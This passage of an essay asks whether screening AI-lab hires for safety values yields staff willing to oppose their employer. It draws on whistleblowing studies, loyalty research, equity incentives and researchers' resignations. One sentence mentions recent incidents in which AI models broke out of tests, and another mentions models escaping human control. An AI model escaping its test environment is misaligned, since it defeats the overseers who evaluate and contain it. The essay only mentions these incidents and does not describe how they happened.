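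Dungan and colleagues cite studies in which people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing. But in a field experiment that recorded what people did, those with higher scores were less likely to report it. People who can see every side of a dilemma may also be good at finding reasons to stay quiet. One experiment can't settle the matter, but it is a reason for caution when interviewers ask candidates to reason through a moral dilemma.

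Fischer and Gollwitzer report that the 2005 analysis found more actual reporting among women, longer-serving employees, better performers and people who were satisfied with their jobs, although each finding rests on only two to six studies. The results for performance and satisfaction count against the idea that whistleblowers are mostly disgruntled. They also ease the worry that employers who select for good performance will screen out people who object.

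Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected a serious economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report one. About four in ten of those with a suspicion had reported it. With a report scored as 5 and silence as 1, this group averaged 2.70, while the hypothetical answers averaged 3.35 on the same five-point scale. Stated intentions exceeded actual reporting, as expected, but the comparison is rough because actual behaviour could score only 1 or 5, while predictions could fall anywhere on the scale.

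This gap is also far smaller than the one in the Dutch experiment. Other surveys of real workplaces find low reporting rates, but well above 9 percent. Fischer and colleagues cite 26 percent among people who had seen wrongdoing at a military base and 39 percent in the Australian public sector. Among the federal employees, the rate was 47 percent. These rates may be inflated, since some people may have forgotten wrongdoing they ignored or claimed reports they never made, and most surveys count telling a supervisor as reporting. Even so, people with time to think probably report more often than students with a few minutes to decide. The experiment may be a better guide than the surveys to how an engineer would react if a manager asked her to sign off on a model that afternoon.

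Oelrich's main finding is that people fail to anticipate how much fear of retaliation will deter them from reporting. In a standard regression, this fear reduced real reporting about four times as much as it reduced hypothetical reporting. A stricter comparison using only people with firm intentions showed no clear difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A job candidate might make this mistake because, in an interview, she can imagine her manager's anger without having to work with that manager the next day.

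### What makes people report

The same person may report one problem and ignore another, depending on what she has seen and where she works. In the studies that Fischer and colleagues review, reporting becomes more common as wrongdoing becomes more severe. This should make dissent more likely at AI companies, since few things could be more severe than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

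People are also more likely to act when they have strong evidence, which is harder to get in AI safety. *When do people whistle-blow?* (Fradera, 2012) summarises a survey by Marcia Miceli and colleagues of 3,288 military and civilian staff who returned questionnaires at a base. Those with more physical or otherwise convincing evidence of wrongdoing were more likely to report it. Doubts about seriousness and proof similarly discouraged the federal employees from reporting. The engineer in the earlier example knows that her colleagues haven't finished testing the model, but she doesn't know that it is dangerous, and her managers may honestly believe that it isn't. The release may also be legal, whereas most of this research concerns fraud, waste and broken rules.

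Miceli's team also found that expertise matters when it fits the problem. A finance specialist is better placed to challenge a strange budget than age discrimination. At an AI company, the people who test models for dangerous abilities would be better placed to object than the many employees in sales, law or recruitment, however much those employees worry about AI. Staff who thought that their co-workers were afraid to report, or that someone else would report, were less likely to act. The second belief could keep people quiet at a company full of staff who care about safety, because each has good reason to expect a colleague to speak up.

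A workplace that welcomes reports tends to get more of them, but it is less clear which policies help. Oelrich found that employees reported more in companies with more compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and likely penalties for misconduct. However, these measures did not reduce employees' fear of retaliation. Among the federal employees, education about reporting made no detectable difference to whether people reported, but those who had received more of it were more likely to keep their reports internal, as were those who thought their organisation was fair. Teaching staff how to report problems may therefore help an AI company hear about them before journalists do.

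The evidence on protection is mixed. Fear of reprisal reduced actual reporting in Oelrich's survey. Among the federal employees, it lowered stated intentions to report but had no detectable effect on actual reporting. This may be because Oelrich asked people what they had feared in the actual case, while the federal employees were asked what would worry them if something happened tomorrow. Fear of reprisal was also strongly correlated with worry about disloyalty among the federal employees, so their effects are hard to separate. The federal employees who cared most about anonymity and protection were less likely to report, so the survey does not show that protection is unnecessary, and better protection might bring forward people who now stay silent.

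Rewards can increase reporting too. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2018) used a laboratory game to study money and public approval as motives for reporting. Managers could break the law in a way that enriched everyone in their firm and harmed the public, and an employee who reported them would lose money. Fischer and colleagues cite this research as evidence that larger payments bring more reports. Employees who own shares in their AI company have the opposite incentive, since a report that damages the company could also make them poorer.

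### What a screen could look for

Nothing in this research would let an interviewer pick out future dissenters with confidence, but a few traits have some evidence behind them.

| Trait | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people outside the organisation | Raised the odds of real reporting by 32% per point | Employees described their values after deciding whether to report |
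| Proactive personality, a tendency to change one's surroundings and resist pressure from them | Correlation of 0.25 with reporting | Staff recalled their own past conduct |
| Low authoritarianism | Predicted refusal in Palermo | Students answered after they had refused or complied |
| Honesty-humility | Correlation of 0.30 with reporting in a game | Correlation of 0.02 in the Dutch experiment, and no clear effect in the hospital scenario |

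Dungan and colleagues also point to laboratory research on moral courage, in which people who were sensitive to injustice were more likely to step in when researchers staged the theft of a phone in front of them. Stopping a thief is different from opposing an employer, but the researchers could observe what people did.

The Palermo experiment also gives some support to asking candidates whether they have objected before. Students who had just refused the professor's favour were twice as likely to refuse the experimenter as students who received only the experimenter's request. Nearly everyone turned the professor down, so the increase probably came from the experience of refusing rather than from differences between the students. If practice has this effect over years as well as minutes, a candidate who has objected before may be more likely to object again. A company could also give staff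 this practice after hiring them, for instance by asking engineers to argue against small decisions before they face a large one.

None of these studies measured concern about AI risk. The closest measure in the table is concern for people outside the organisation, since someone who fears an AI catastrophe usually fears it on behalf of others. But people can also worry about AI mainly because they find the problem interesting or because everyone they respect worries about it, and even someone who worries a great deal can hate arguments.

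Fischer and colleagues divide the decision to report into four parts, which can overlap or repeat. A person has to notice that something is wrong, accept that it is her responsibility to act, work out how to respond, and decide that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Concern about AI risk should help most with noticing. An engineer who has thought for years about how a model could escape human control will recognise warning signs that a colleague would miss, and she may need less proof to take them seriously. She will also raise more false alarms, and a company that wants dissent has to tolerate them.

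Recognising a problem is often easier than acting on it. In the hospital study, people who judged the cost-cutting more harshly were more likely to disclose it, but the correlation was only 0.20. In Palermo, most people who read about the request said they would refuse it and gave moral reasons, but most who faced it alone complied. If AI employees are similar, many will see that a decision is unsafe and go along with it anyway.

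## Shared mission, loyalty and willingness to oppose the employer

Some people go along with a risky decision because they have thought it over and concluded that it is right, rather than out of fear. This is a particular problem for values screening at Anthropic, because the company was founded on the argument that building a dangerous technology can be the safer choice.

### Why a careful company might stay in the race

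The argument starts from the belief that somebody will build extremely powerful AI whatever any one company does. A careless developer would be more likely than a careful one to cause a disaster. A careful company can influence how others build AI through its research and its advice to governments, but only while its own models are among the best. If it stopped alone, it would lose that influence and the danger would remain. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap, because stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it".

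The argument may be right, but an employee can't easily check it. The company's own releases may push rivals to move faster, and those rivals may be no more careless than the company is. There will also nearly always be a competitor close behind, so the argument could justify almost any launch unless the company says in advance what would make it stop.

Suppose the managers in the earlier example defend releasing the half-tested model by saying that a less careful rival is about to release its own, and that whoever leads will set the standard for everyone else. The engineer thinks the launch would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. She should object if she thinks letting the rival lead would add half a point, but help with the launch if she thinks it would add two.

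A colleague who cares just as much about preventing a catastrophe could reach the opposite conclusion by guessing differently about the rival. Caring twice as much would not change either engineer's answer, because it doubles the weight of both risks. It would only make each of them more willing to make sacrifices to act on that answer. An interviewer who learns how much candidates worry about AI therefore learns little about which side they would take.

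It would be more useful to know whose estimate of the rival they would believe. Most employees will get theirs from the company's leaders, who know more about competitors but also want to launch. Some people would object whatever the estimates were. An engineer might hold that no private company has the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it, even if a rival would impose a larger one.

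All these engineers are committed to safety. An employee who is instead committed to a company because she believes it serves safety will behave in much the same way for as long as it does. If the company starts making the world more dangerous, an employee committed to safety has a reason to oppose it at once, while one committed to the company may notice later because she relies on its leaders for her understanding of the risks. By then she has friends and years of work there.

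Commitment to safety can also turn into commitment to the company without anyone intending it. A researcher might join because AI frightens her, come to trust her colleagues, and after two years think of the company's success as the cause she joined for. An interviewer would struggle to predict this, because most applicants sincerely believe both that safety matters and that the company serves it. The interviewer could ask what the company would have to do before the candidate wanted it to fail, but few candidates would feel free to answer fully when speaking to someone deciding whether to hire them.

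### How belonging discourages reporting

Worry about disloyalty made the federal employees in the last section less likely to report wrongdoing. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, had already studied the conflict between fairness and loyalty in a series of online experiments. They asked 83 people to choose between the two values, for instance by saying whether they would rather be friends with someone impartial or someone devoted to family and friends. The same people then rated how likely they were to report seven offences, from the theft of a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing.

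People who preferred fairness were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. On a seven-point scale, willingness averaged 5.3 when the offender was a stranger and 4.3 when the offender was a close relative.

To test whether values cause the difference, Waytz and colleagues asked 142 other people to write short essays. Half explained why it is more important to be just than loyal, and half argued the reverse. Those who argued for justice were then more willing to report offences (*d* = 0.47). The effect was somewhat smaller (*d* = 0.36) when the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays as a separate study so that participants would not guess the purpose.

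The essays made almost no difference to whether people would report a stranger. They made the most difference for family members, with a gap between the two groups of 0.9 points in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. Loyalty therefore seems to protect particular people, which is relevant to an engineer whose report about a launch would name colleagues she eats lunch with. However, these answers were hypothetical and did not involve protecting an employer. In another of the studies, which asked about real decisions, people who had reported someone mostly cited fairness, while those who had stayed silent mostly cited loyalty. They may have chosen the more flattering explanation afterwards.

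Attachment to an employer can also lead people to do wrong on its behalf. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) surveyed employees about how strongly they identified with their organisation (roughly, how far they felt its successes and failures as their own) and whether they would do things like misrepresent the truth to make the organisation look good. Employees who identified strongly were more willing to do so if they also believed strongly in returning favours. An AI researcher who feels that her company has given her important work and made her rich might repay it by playing down a worrying test result. However, the study only correlates employees' descriptions of themselves, so it can't show that identification causes misconduct.

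### Insiders and outsiders

Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, argue that the effect of belonging to a close-knit group on whistleblowing depends on whether the wrongdoer is also a member. Members hesitate to report one another because they want to protect each other and the group's reputation. When the wrongdoer is an outsider, they fear retaliation less because they can expect colleagues to believe and support them.

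Bergemann and Aven tested this using the same survey of federal employees in 24 departments and agencies that Dungan and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Their sample was 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee and had clearly either reported it or kept it from anyone with authority. They measured cohesion by how much each employee agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit. Employees who saw their unit as more cohesive were less likely to report wrongdoing involving one of its members and more likely to report wrongdoing by people outside it.

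Bergemann and Aven found the same pattern, less reporting in more cohesive teams, in an experiment with written scenarios. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because reporting a colleague damaged relations in the team, and employees who had done so then described their team as uncooperative.

They also found it when 33,755 employees said whom they would report in future. They compared each person's willingness to report a given type of wrongdoer with that person's average across six types. The result therefore shows whom people in cohesive groups would rather report, but not whether such groups make more reports overall.

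At an AI company, employees' willingness to dissent would depend largely on which group they feel they belong to. If they are attached mainly to their own teams, a close-knit safety team might readily support a member who reports the product team. But a shared mission may make the whole company feel like one team, with its leaders as insiders and rival laboratories as outsiders. Staff could then find it easy to criticise OpenAI or a Chinese developer but hard to criticise their own managers, and the third premise of the argument for screening would fail.

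This goes well beyond the federal evidence, because the outsiders in the survey worked for the same government as the people who reported them. Still, it suggests that, as a precaution, a company could put the people who test its models in a separate team from the people who build them, and let the testers become close to one another.

### Loyalty to a wider group

So far, loyalty has mostly been a reason not to report. But Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue in *Conflicting Loyalties* that people can be loyal to several groups at once, and that loyalty to the widest group may favour reporting. Their opening example is Sophie Zhang. In 2020, soon after Facebook dismissed her, she leaked a memo alleging that the company had let politicians around the world misuse its platform. She described herself as "caught between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world".

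Van Houwelingen and colleagues reasoned that wider groups are usually more abstract. Society is harder to picture than a colleague, so people who think about a dilemma in abstract terms should give society more weight. The researchers tested this in three studies with 929 people in total.

The first study involved about 400 online workers. The researchers drew some participants' attention to loyalty and others' to fairness, then showed them survey answers that contained plain lies. The answers were attributed to a fellow worker, whom the researchers had invented. Participants could protect him by marking the answers as trustworthy, but were warned that doing so would reflect badly on the whole community of online workers. In the second study, the researchers varied how distant in time the offence seemed, since people tend to think more abstractly about distant events.

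Abstract thinking increased reporting, especially among people who had loyalty in mind, possibly because it led them to identify more with humanity as a whole. The third study found, though only as a correlation, that among people who cared more about loyalty, abstract thinkers identified more with humanity, and that people who did so were more likely to report.

This is encouraging for a company that screens for concern about AI risk. Someone who fears for humanity's survival presumably feels some loyalty to humanity, so the screen might find some people who would report their employer out of that loyalty.

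But participants in the first study had been told which choice was better for the wider group. An AI company's leaders tell staff that the company's success is good for humanity. An engineer who believes them feels no conflict between loyalty to the company and loyalty to humanity, and her love of humanity gives her another reason to help with the launch. Abstract thinking might even make matters worse by turning her attention from the unfinished tests to humanity's future.

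### What disagreement does to a decision-maker

Employees who disagree with their leaders may restrain them without voicing their disagreement. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how this could work. A decision-maker, who has information about which project is likely to succeed, chooses one, and an implementer, who may not have that information, carries it out. Each has a favourite project, and the chosen project needs the implementer's effort to succeed.

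"Dissent" in this model means only that the two prefer different projects. The implementer works less hard on a project he doesn't believe in, which Landier and colleagues called "passive resistance" in their 2005 draft. He never has to complain, sign a petition or resign.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A manager must choose between launching a model now and delaying it. She values a successful launch at 3 and a successful delay at 2. Only one plan is right. The plan she chooses succeeds if it is the right one and her engineer works hard on it, and otherwise it is worth nothing to either of them. The manager and engineer can both see from the evidence that launching has a 45 percent chance of being right and delaying has a 55 percent chance.

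1. If she could count on the engineer's effort, launching would be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to her, and delaying would be worth 0.55 × 2 = 1.10. She would launch, even though the evidence favours delay.
2. Suppose hard work costs the engineer 1. If he shares her preferences, the launch is worth 1.35 to him too, so he works hard and she gets her way.
3. Suppose instead that he values a successful launch at 2 and a successful delay at 3. The launch is now worth only 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 to him, less than the cost of the work, so he would not put in the effort and the launch would fail.
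4. Delaying is worth 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 to him, so he would work hard on that. The manager can foresee all this and chooses to delay.

The engineer's different preferences have made the manager follow the evidence, which raises the chance of success from 45 to 55 percent. But they can also lead her to the wrong decision. Suppose that new evidence gives launching a 55 percent chance of being right, and that working hard lowers the engineer's payoff by 1.2. Launching is worth only 1.10 to him, so he won't work hard on it, and the manager has to delay when she should launch.

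| Chance that launching is right | Engineer shares her preferences | Engineer prefers delay, effort costs 1 | Engineer prefers delay, effort costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Launch, 45% chance of success | Delay, 55% | Delay, 55% |
| 55% | Launch, 55% | Launch, 55% | Delay, 45% |

This second effect, that people work less willingly on projects they would not have chosen, is the drawback of dissent in the model. Landier and colleagues conclude that an organisation can have too little disagreement as well as too much.

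They also found a less obvious benefit that matters when the implementer can't see the evidence. If a manager would order a launch whatever she knew, her order gives the engineer no information about whether launching is wise. But if she has to worry about a reluctant engineer, she will order a launch only when the evidence for it is strong. The engineer then has more reason to trust her order and work hard on it.

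In the model, hiring like-minded people brings the swift cooperation that Anthropic expects from a shared mission, but it also gives leaders less reason to check their preferences against the evidence. Values screening would make leaders more careful if it selected people who worry about safety more than the leaders do. It would make them less careful if it selected people who share their view of when a risk is worth taking, even if everyone at the company worries a great deal about safety.

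The mechanism works only if the reluctant engineer has leverage. The model also leaves out everyone outside the organisation. Success in the model means success for the two people inside, so a launch could succeed and still harm the public.

Some evidence from real companies fits the model. In *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013) counted top executives as independent if they joined the company before the current chief executive took over. Companies with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders earned less after large acquisitions. The pattern held after controlling for board independence. This is a correlation, however, and failing companies may be more likely to replace their executives. Almost nobody could count as independent by this measure at a company still run by its founding chief executive, such as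 Anthropic.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he had moved from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

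Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and he thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. His resignation passes all three tests for dissent, since he opposed his leaders' strategy over safety and gave up money to do it. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Because he was not protesting against a particular unsafe decision, his case is weak evidence about whether screened staff would report a skipped test.

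It is more useful as evidence about loyalty to a mission. Coxon, the researcher mentioned earlier, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes better than OpenAI's but were caught in a race. He wrote that they carry on because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. In terms of the thought experiment, he suspected his colleagues of overestimating the danger of letting a rival lead.

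Bergemann and Aven cite research in which cohesive groups were more biased against outsiders, so the suspicion is reasonable. Coxon had also worked at one of the rivals. But his description of OpenAI gives Anthropic's staff some grounds for their fear, because they worry about competitors whose employees have not grasped the stakes.

Coxon objected to a private company taking that risk, as well as to the risk's size. He called entering the final stage of the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). The engineer who thinks no company has the right to impose such a risk holds a similar position, and a better estimate of what rivals might do would not change her mind.

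Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

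The other was Samuel Marks, who leads a team called Cognitive Oversight and said he was speaking only for himself. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept developing AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

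These replies only partly pass the first test, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon said something similar. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He said "We need to slow down" in an interview published the same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Hubinger and Marks had posted before either interview, but Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so they had little reason to think that alarm about AI would offend him. Hubinger took a larger risk when he wrote that the company had no plan, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

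This can be read as a success for values screening. Anthropic set out to hire people who understood the danger, and when a colleague resigned over it, two of its senior researchers publicly confirmed that the danger was real. That helped outsiders, because a legislator can dismiss one departing employee as a crank more easily than the person who runs the company's alignment research. Paddo thinks this confirmation explains why Coxon's first post reached 169 million views when similar warnings had reached far fewer people. That may be partly right, though the Wall Street Journal also had an exclusive ready 18 minutes before he posted.

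However, screening cannot fully explain the candour. OpenAI has no comparable reputation for rejecting candidates over their values, yet Paddo reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded by calling for "extreme caution", and that two of its safety staff said the laboratories should slow down. The recent incidents in which models broke out of tests had frightened people at both companies.

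The less flattering reading is that Anthropic's screening selects people who have good reasons to carry on. An engineer who had never thought about extinction might be horrified to learn that her head of alignment research put the risk above 10 percent, and refuse to continue. A colleague who had accepted both the danger and the argument for staying in the race before she applied would learn nothing new. Paddo makes a similar criticism of Amodei, who agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy. In an essay published the day before the CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

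Hubinger and Marks both work on safety, and someone who thinks the danger is real has an obvious reason to keep doing that work, so it would be unfair to conclude that they stayed out of loyalty. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he could reasonably think that his job added to the danger. But not all safety staff choose to stay. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join an organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

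The two readings are compatible, because screening for people who share their leaders' fears and strategy would produce both the candour and the decision to carry on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a similarly mixed view, crediting the company with a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". The evidence is better for candour than for opposition. Hubinger and Marks described the danger frankly, but in their replies, as reported, neither asked Anthropic to cancel a launch or stop a training run. In the terms of Landier and colleagues' model, leaders can proceed with a project if the people who carry it out are frightened but still willing to work hard on it.

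Coxon, the one who stopped working, presumably passed the culture interview, so the screen did admit at least one person who would act on his worries even to his own detriment. He had been there for only four months, which may have made leaving easier, although in whistleblowing research longer-serving employees report wrongdoing more often. His departure left Anthropic with one fewer employee who rejected its reason for staying in the race, which is the drawback of easy exit that Hirschman described.

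## Pay, departures and dismissals after hiring

When someone like Coxon leaves, the remaining employees are a little more alike as a group. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider built a theory of organisations on this idea in 1987. He argued that people apply to places where they expect to fit in, employers choose the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. He called these steps attraction, selection and attrition, and predicted that they would make a workforce increasingly uniform until it became ingrown and resistant to change.

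Values screening affects only which applicants a company hires. A company could choose well and still have few dissenters, because high pay had changed who applied or because the dissenters it hired kept leaving.

Some evidence supports Schneider's theory. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, compared about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that managers at the same organisation tended to have similar personalities, though a sample that large would reveal even a slight resemblance. Denton's *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (1999) found that personality varied less among longer-serving employees. This may be because misfits left or because people grew more like their colleagues.

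The evidence on attraction is weaker. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. None of these studies looked at dissent.

Anthropic has probably grown too fast for attrition to have shaped its workforce much. Its staff more than doubled between February and November 2026, so more than half have worked there for less than a year. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. For now, its capacity for dissent depends mostly on who has applied recently and their reasons for applying.

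### Does high pay attract less public-spirited applicants?

Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Dario Amodei has worried that the sums on offer could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000, plus shares, for staff software engineers, a senior grade. People who joined in 2021 were taking a chance on a company with no product, but by the summer of 2026 a new employee could expect a stock market listing within months.

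Economists have tested whether better rewards attract less public-spirited applicants, using real vacancies for public-service jobs in poorer countries.

| Job | What the researchers varied | Public spirit of applicants | After hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community development agents, Mexico | A monthly wage of about $500 or $375 | Slightly higher at the higher wage | Not measured |
| Rural health assistants, Zambia | A poster about careers or about serving the community | Lower with the career poster, but possibly by chance | Recruits equally public-spirited; those from the career poster performed better |
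| Village health promoters, Uganda | What potential applicants expected to earn | Higher expected earnings discouraged the most public-spirited | Public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better |

The Mexican experiment is the most encouraging for a company that pays well. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* describes how the government advertised the higher wage at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and the lower one at 41. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test and 0.09 higher on motivation for public service. But applicants answered the motivation questions in an exam for the job, and those who stood to earn more had more reason to exaggerate their compassion. Part of that small difference could therefore come from faking.

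In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied career prospects rather than pay. The poster for a new health job included the words "Want to serve your community?" in some Zambian districts and "gain skills and boost your career" in others. Applicants who answered the career poster had better exam results. They also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on concern for their community, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

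The gap disappeared among the people local panels then hired. Recruits from the career poster made 29 percent more household visits, and the share of underweight young children in their areas was 25 percent lower.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that a talented person can earn more elsewhere, so she will apply for a modest rural health job only if she cares about the work. The career poster did attract people who cared less, but most of them were weaker candidates, whom the panels rejected.

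This reasoning works badly for Anthropic in 2026. A brilliant engineer gives up little or nothing by joining one of the best-paying employers in the world, so her application is weak evidence of what she cares about. An application in 2021 was better evidence, and so was an employee's decision to stay in 2025 if it meant turning down one of the huge offers competitors were making.

In Uganda, potential applicants seem to have treated the pay as information about the job. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found that people expected a better-paid position to do less good for the community, which put off those who most wanted to do good. According to the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development's summary of the paper, higher pay attracted 36 percent more applicants but discouraged public-spirited candidates, who were more likely to stay in the job.

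If applicants read pay this way, Anthropic's stock question may deter some who want to get rich. They can fake a good answer, but they also learn that the company is at least considering a future in which their shares are worthless. However, the warning comes late in the process, and a hypothetical crash may matter little to them compared with a real stock market listing.

One of the three experiments found clear harm from better rewards, and the other two did not. All three concerned people's wish to help their neighbours, and the difference in pay in Mexico was about $125 a month. They offer little guidance on the effect of very large rewards.

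### Shares and silence

After joining, an employee owns shares, which give her a reason to worry about the company's share price. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion in equity. That is an average of more than $40 million each, but if the total includes the seven co-founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, everyone else averages about $17 million at most. Recent hires presumably have far less.

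Suppose the engineer who knows about the half-tested model owns $10 million in shares and thinks going to a regulator would cut the share price by 5 percent. Reporting would then cost her $500,000, even if nobody found out she had done it, and would cost her colleagues more than $11 billion in total. If she worries about disloyalty, her colleagues' loss may deter her more than her own.

The best-known evidence that employers can buy silence in this way concerns stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Bad news reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. An option to buy at $100 is worth $10 if used when the share trades at $110, but nothing if the price falls to $100.

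Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied companies accused of misreporting their finances. Fortune (2017) reports that the sample was 663 companies, all of which faced litigation between 1996 and 2011. The accused companies granted 14 percent more stock options during the periods of alleged misreporting than companies that were not accused, and their rate of grants fell by 32 percent afterwards. Companies with no whistleblower had granted 78 percent more options than those that an insider exposed. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving ordinary employees a financial reason to stay quiet.

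In his *Discussion of* the paper, Sloan called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for research that would rule out other explanations. One such explanation is that a fast-growing company short of cash may pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its results, without intending the options to keep anybody quiet. Rajgopal himself also points to culture, remarking in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) that whistleblowers are less likely to come forward where a company's culture is poor.

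Shares could even encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that long-term shareholders want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. An AI employee who expects to own her shares for ten years should likewise want her company to fix a dangerous model before it hurts someone and leads to ruinous lawsuits. She would have less reason to care if she planned to sell next spring.

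OpenAI had a more direct hold over its former staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed exit agreements under which people could lose even their vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Employees normally keep vested equity whatever they later say about the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign even though the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

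After the story appeared, Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the promise. But the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out, and anyone it silenced would have looked content to outsiders. The same summer, Anthropic admitted that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said it had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them.

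Wealth plausibly makes employees braver. An engineer with a mortgage and no savings can't afford to lose her job, while a colleague with several million dollars can resign and never work again. Losing $500,000 also matters less to someone who has $10 million. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the possibility of mass departures on the day the company listed.

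The listing should also reduce Anthropic's leverage over its staff. Employees of a private AI company usually need its cooperation to sell their shares. OpenAI, for example, could decide who took part in its share sales. After a listing, employees can sell on the open market once any restrictions end. Anthropic let employees other than founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Someone with $10 million in shares could have raised $1 million before tax, enough to live on while looking for another job.

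This argument works better for resignation than for other kinds of dissent. An employee who leaves quietly keeps her vested shares at full value and loses only the unvested ones, as Coxon did. One who accuses the company in public could lower the value of every share she still owns. Wealth makes it easier to leave, but while she holds a large stake, it also gives her a reason to leave quietly. Once she has sold most of her shares, she has much less money to lose by speaking out.

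Employees who own shares may even oppose the company's own safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders can dissolve it by majority vote if all seven co-founders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model. Amodei said at the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Even if he keeps that commitment, his staff could still give in to the pressure.

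### When the objectors leave

OpenAI has several times lost people who objected to its approach to safety. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts with Altman also played a part. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, some of the people most likely to have sided with the directors had been gone for almost three years.

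The next large wave of departures came in 2024. A year earlier, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the 30 or so people who worked on the long-term risks of AI had left the company.

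*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic working on safeguards, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't name a decision he opposed. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI, objected in the New York Times to a specific decision, the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that this would give the company a reason to manipulate its users.

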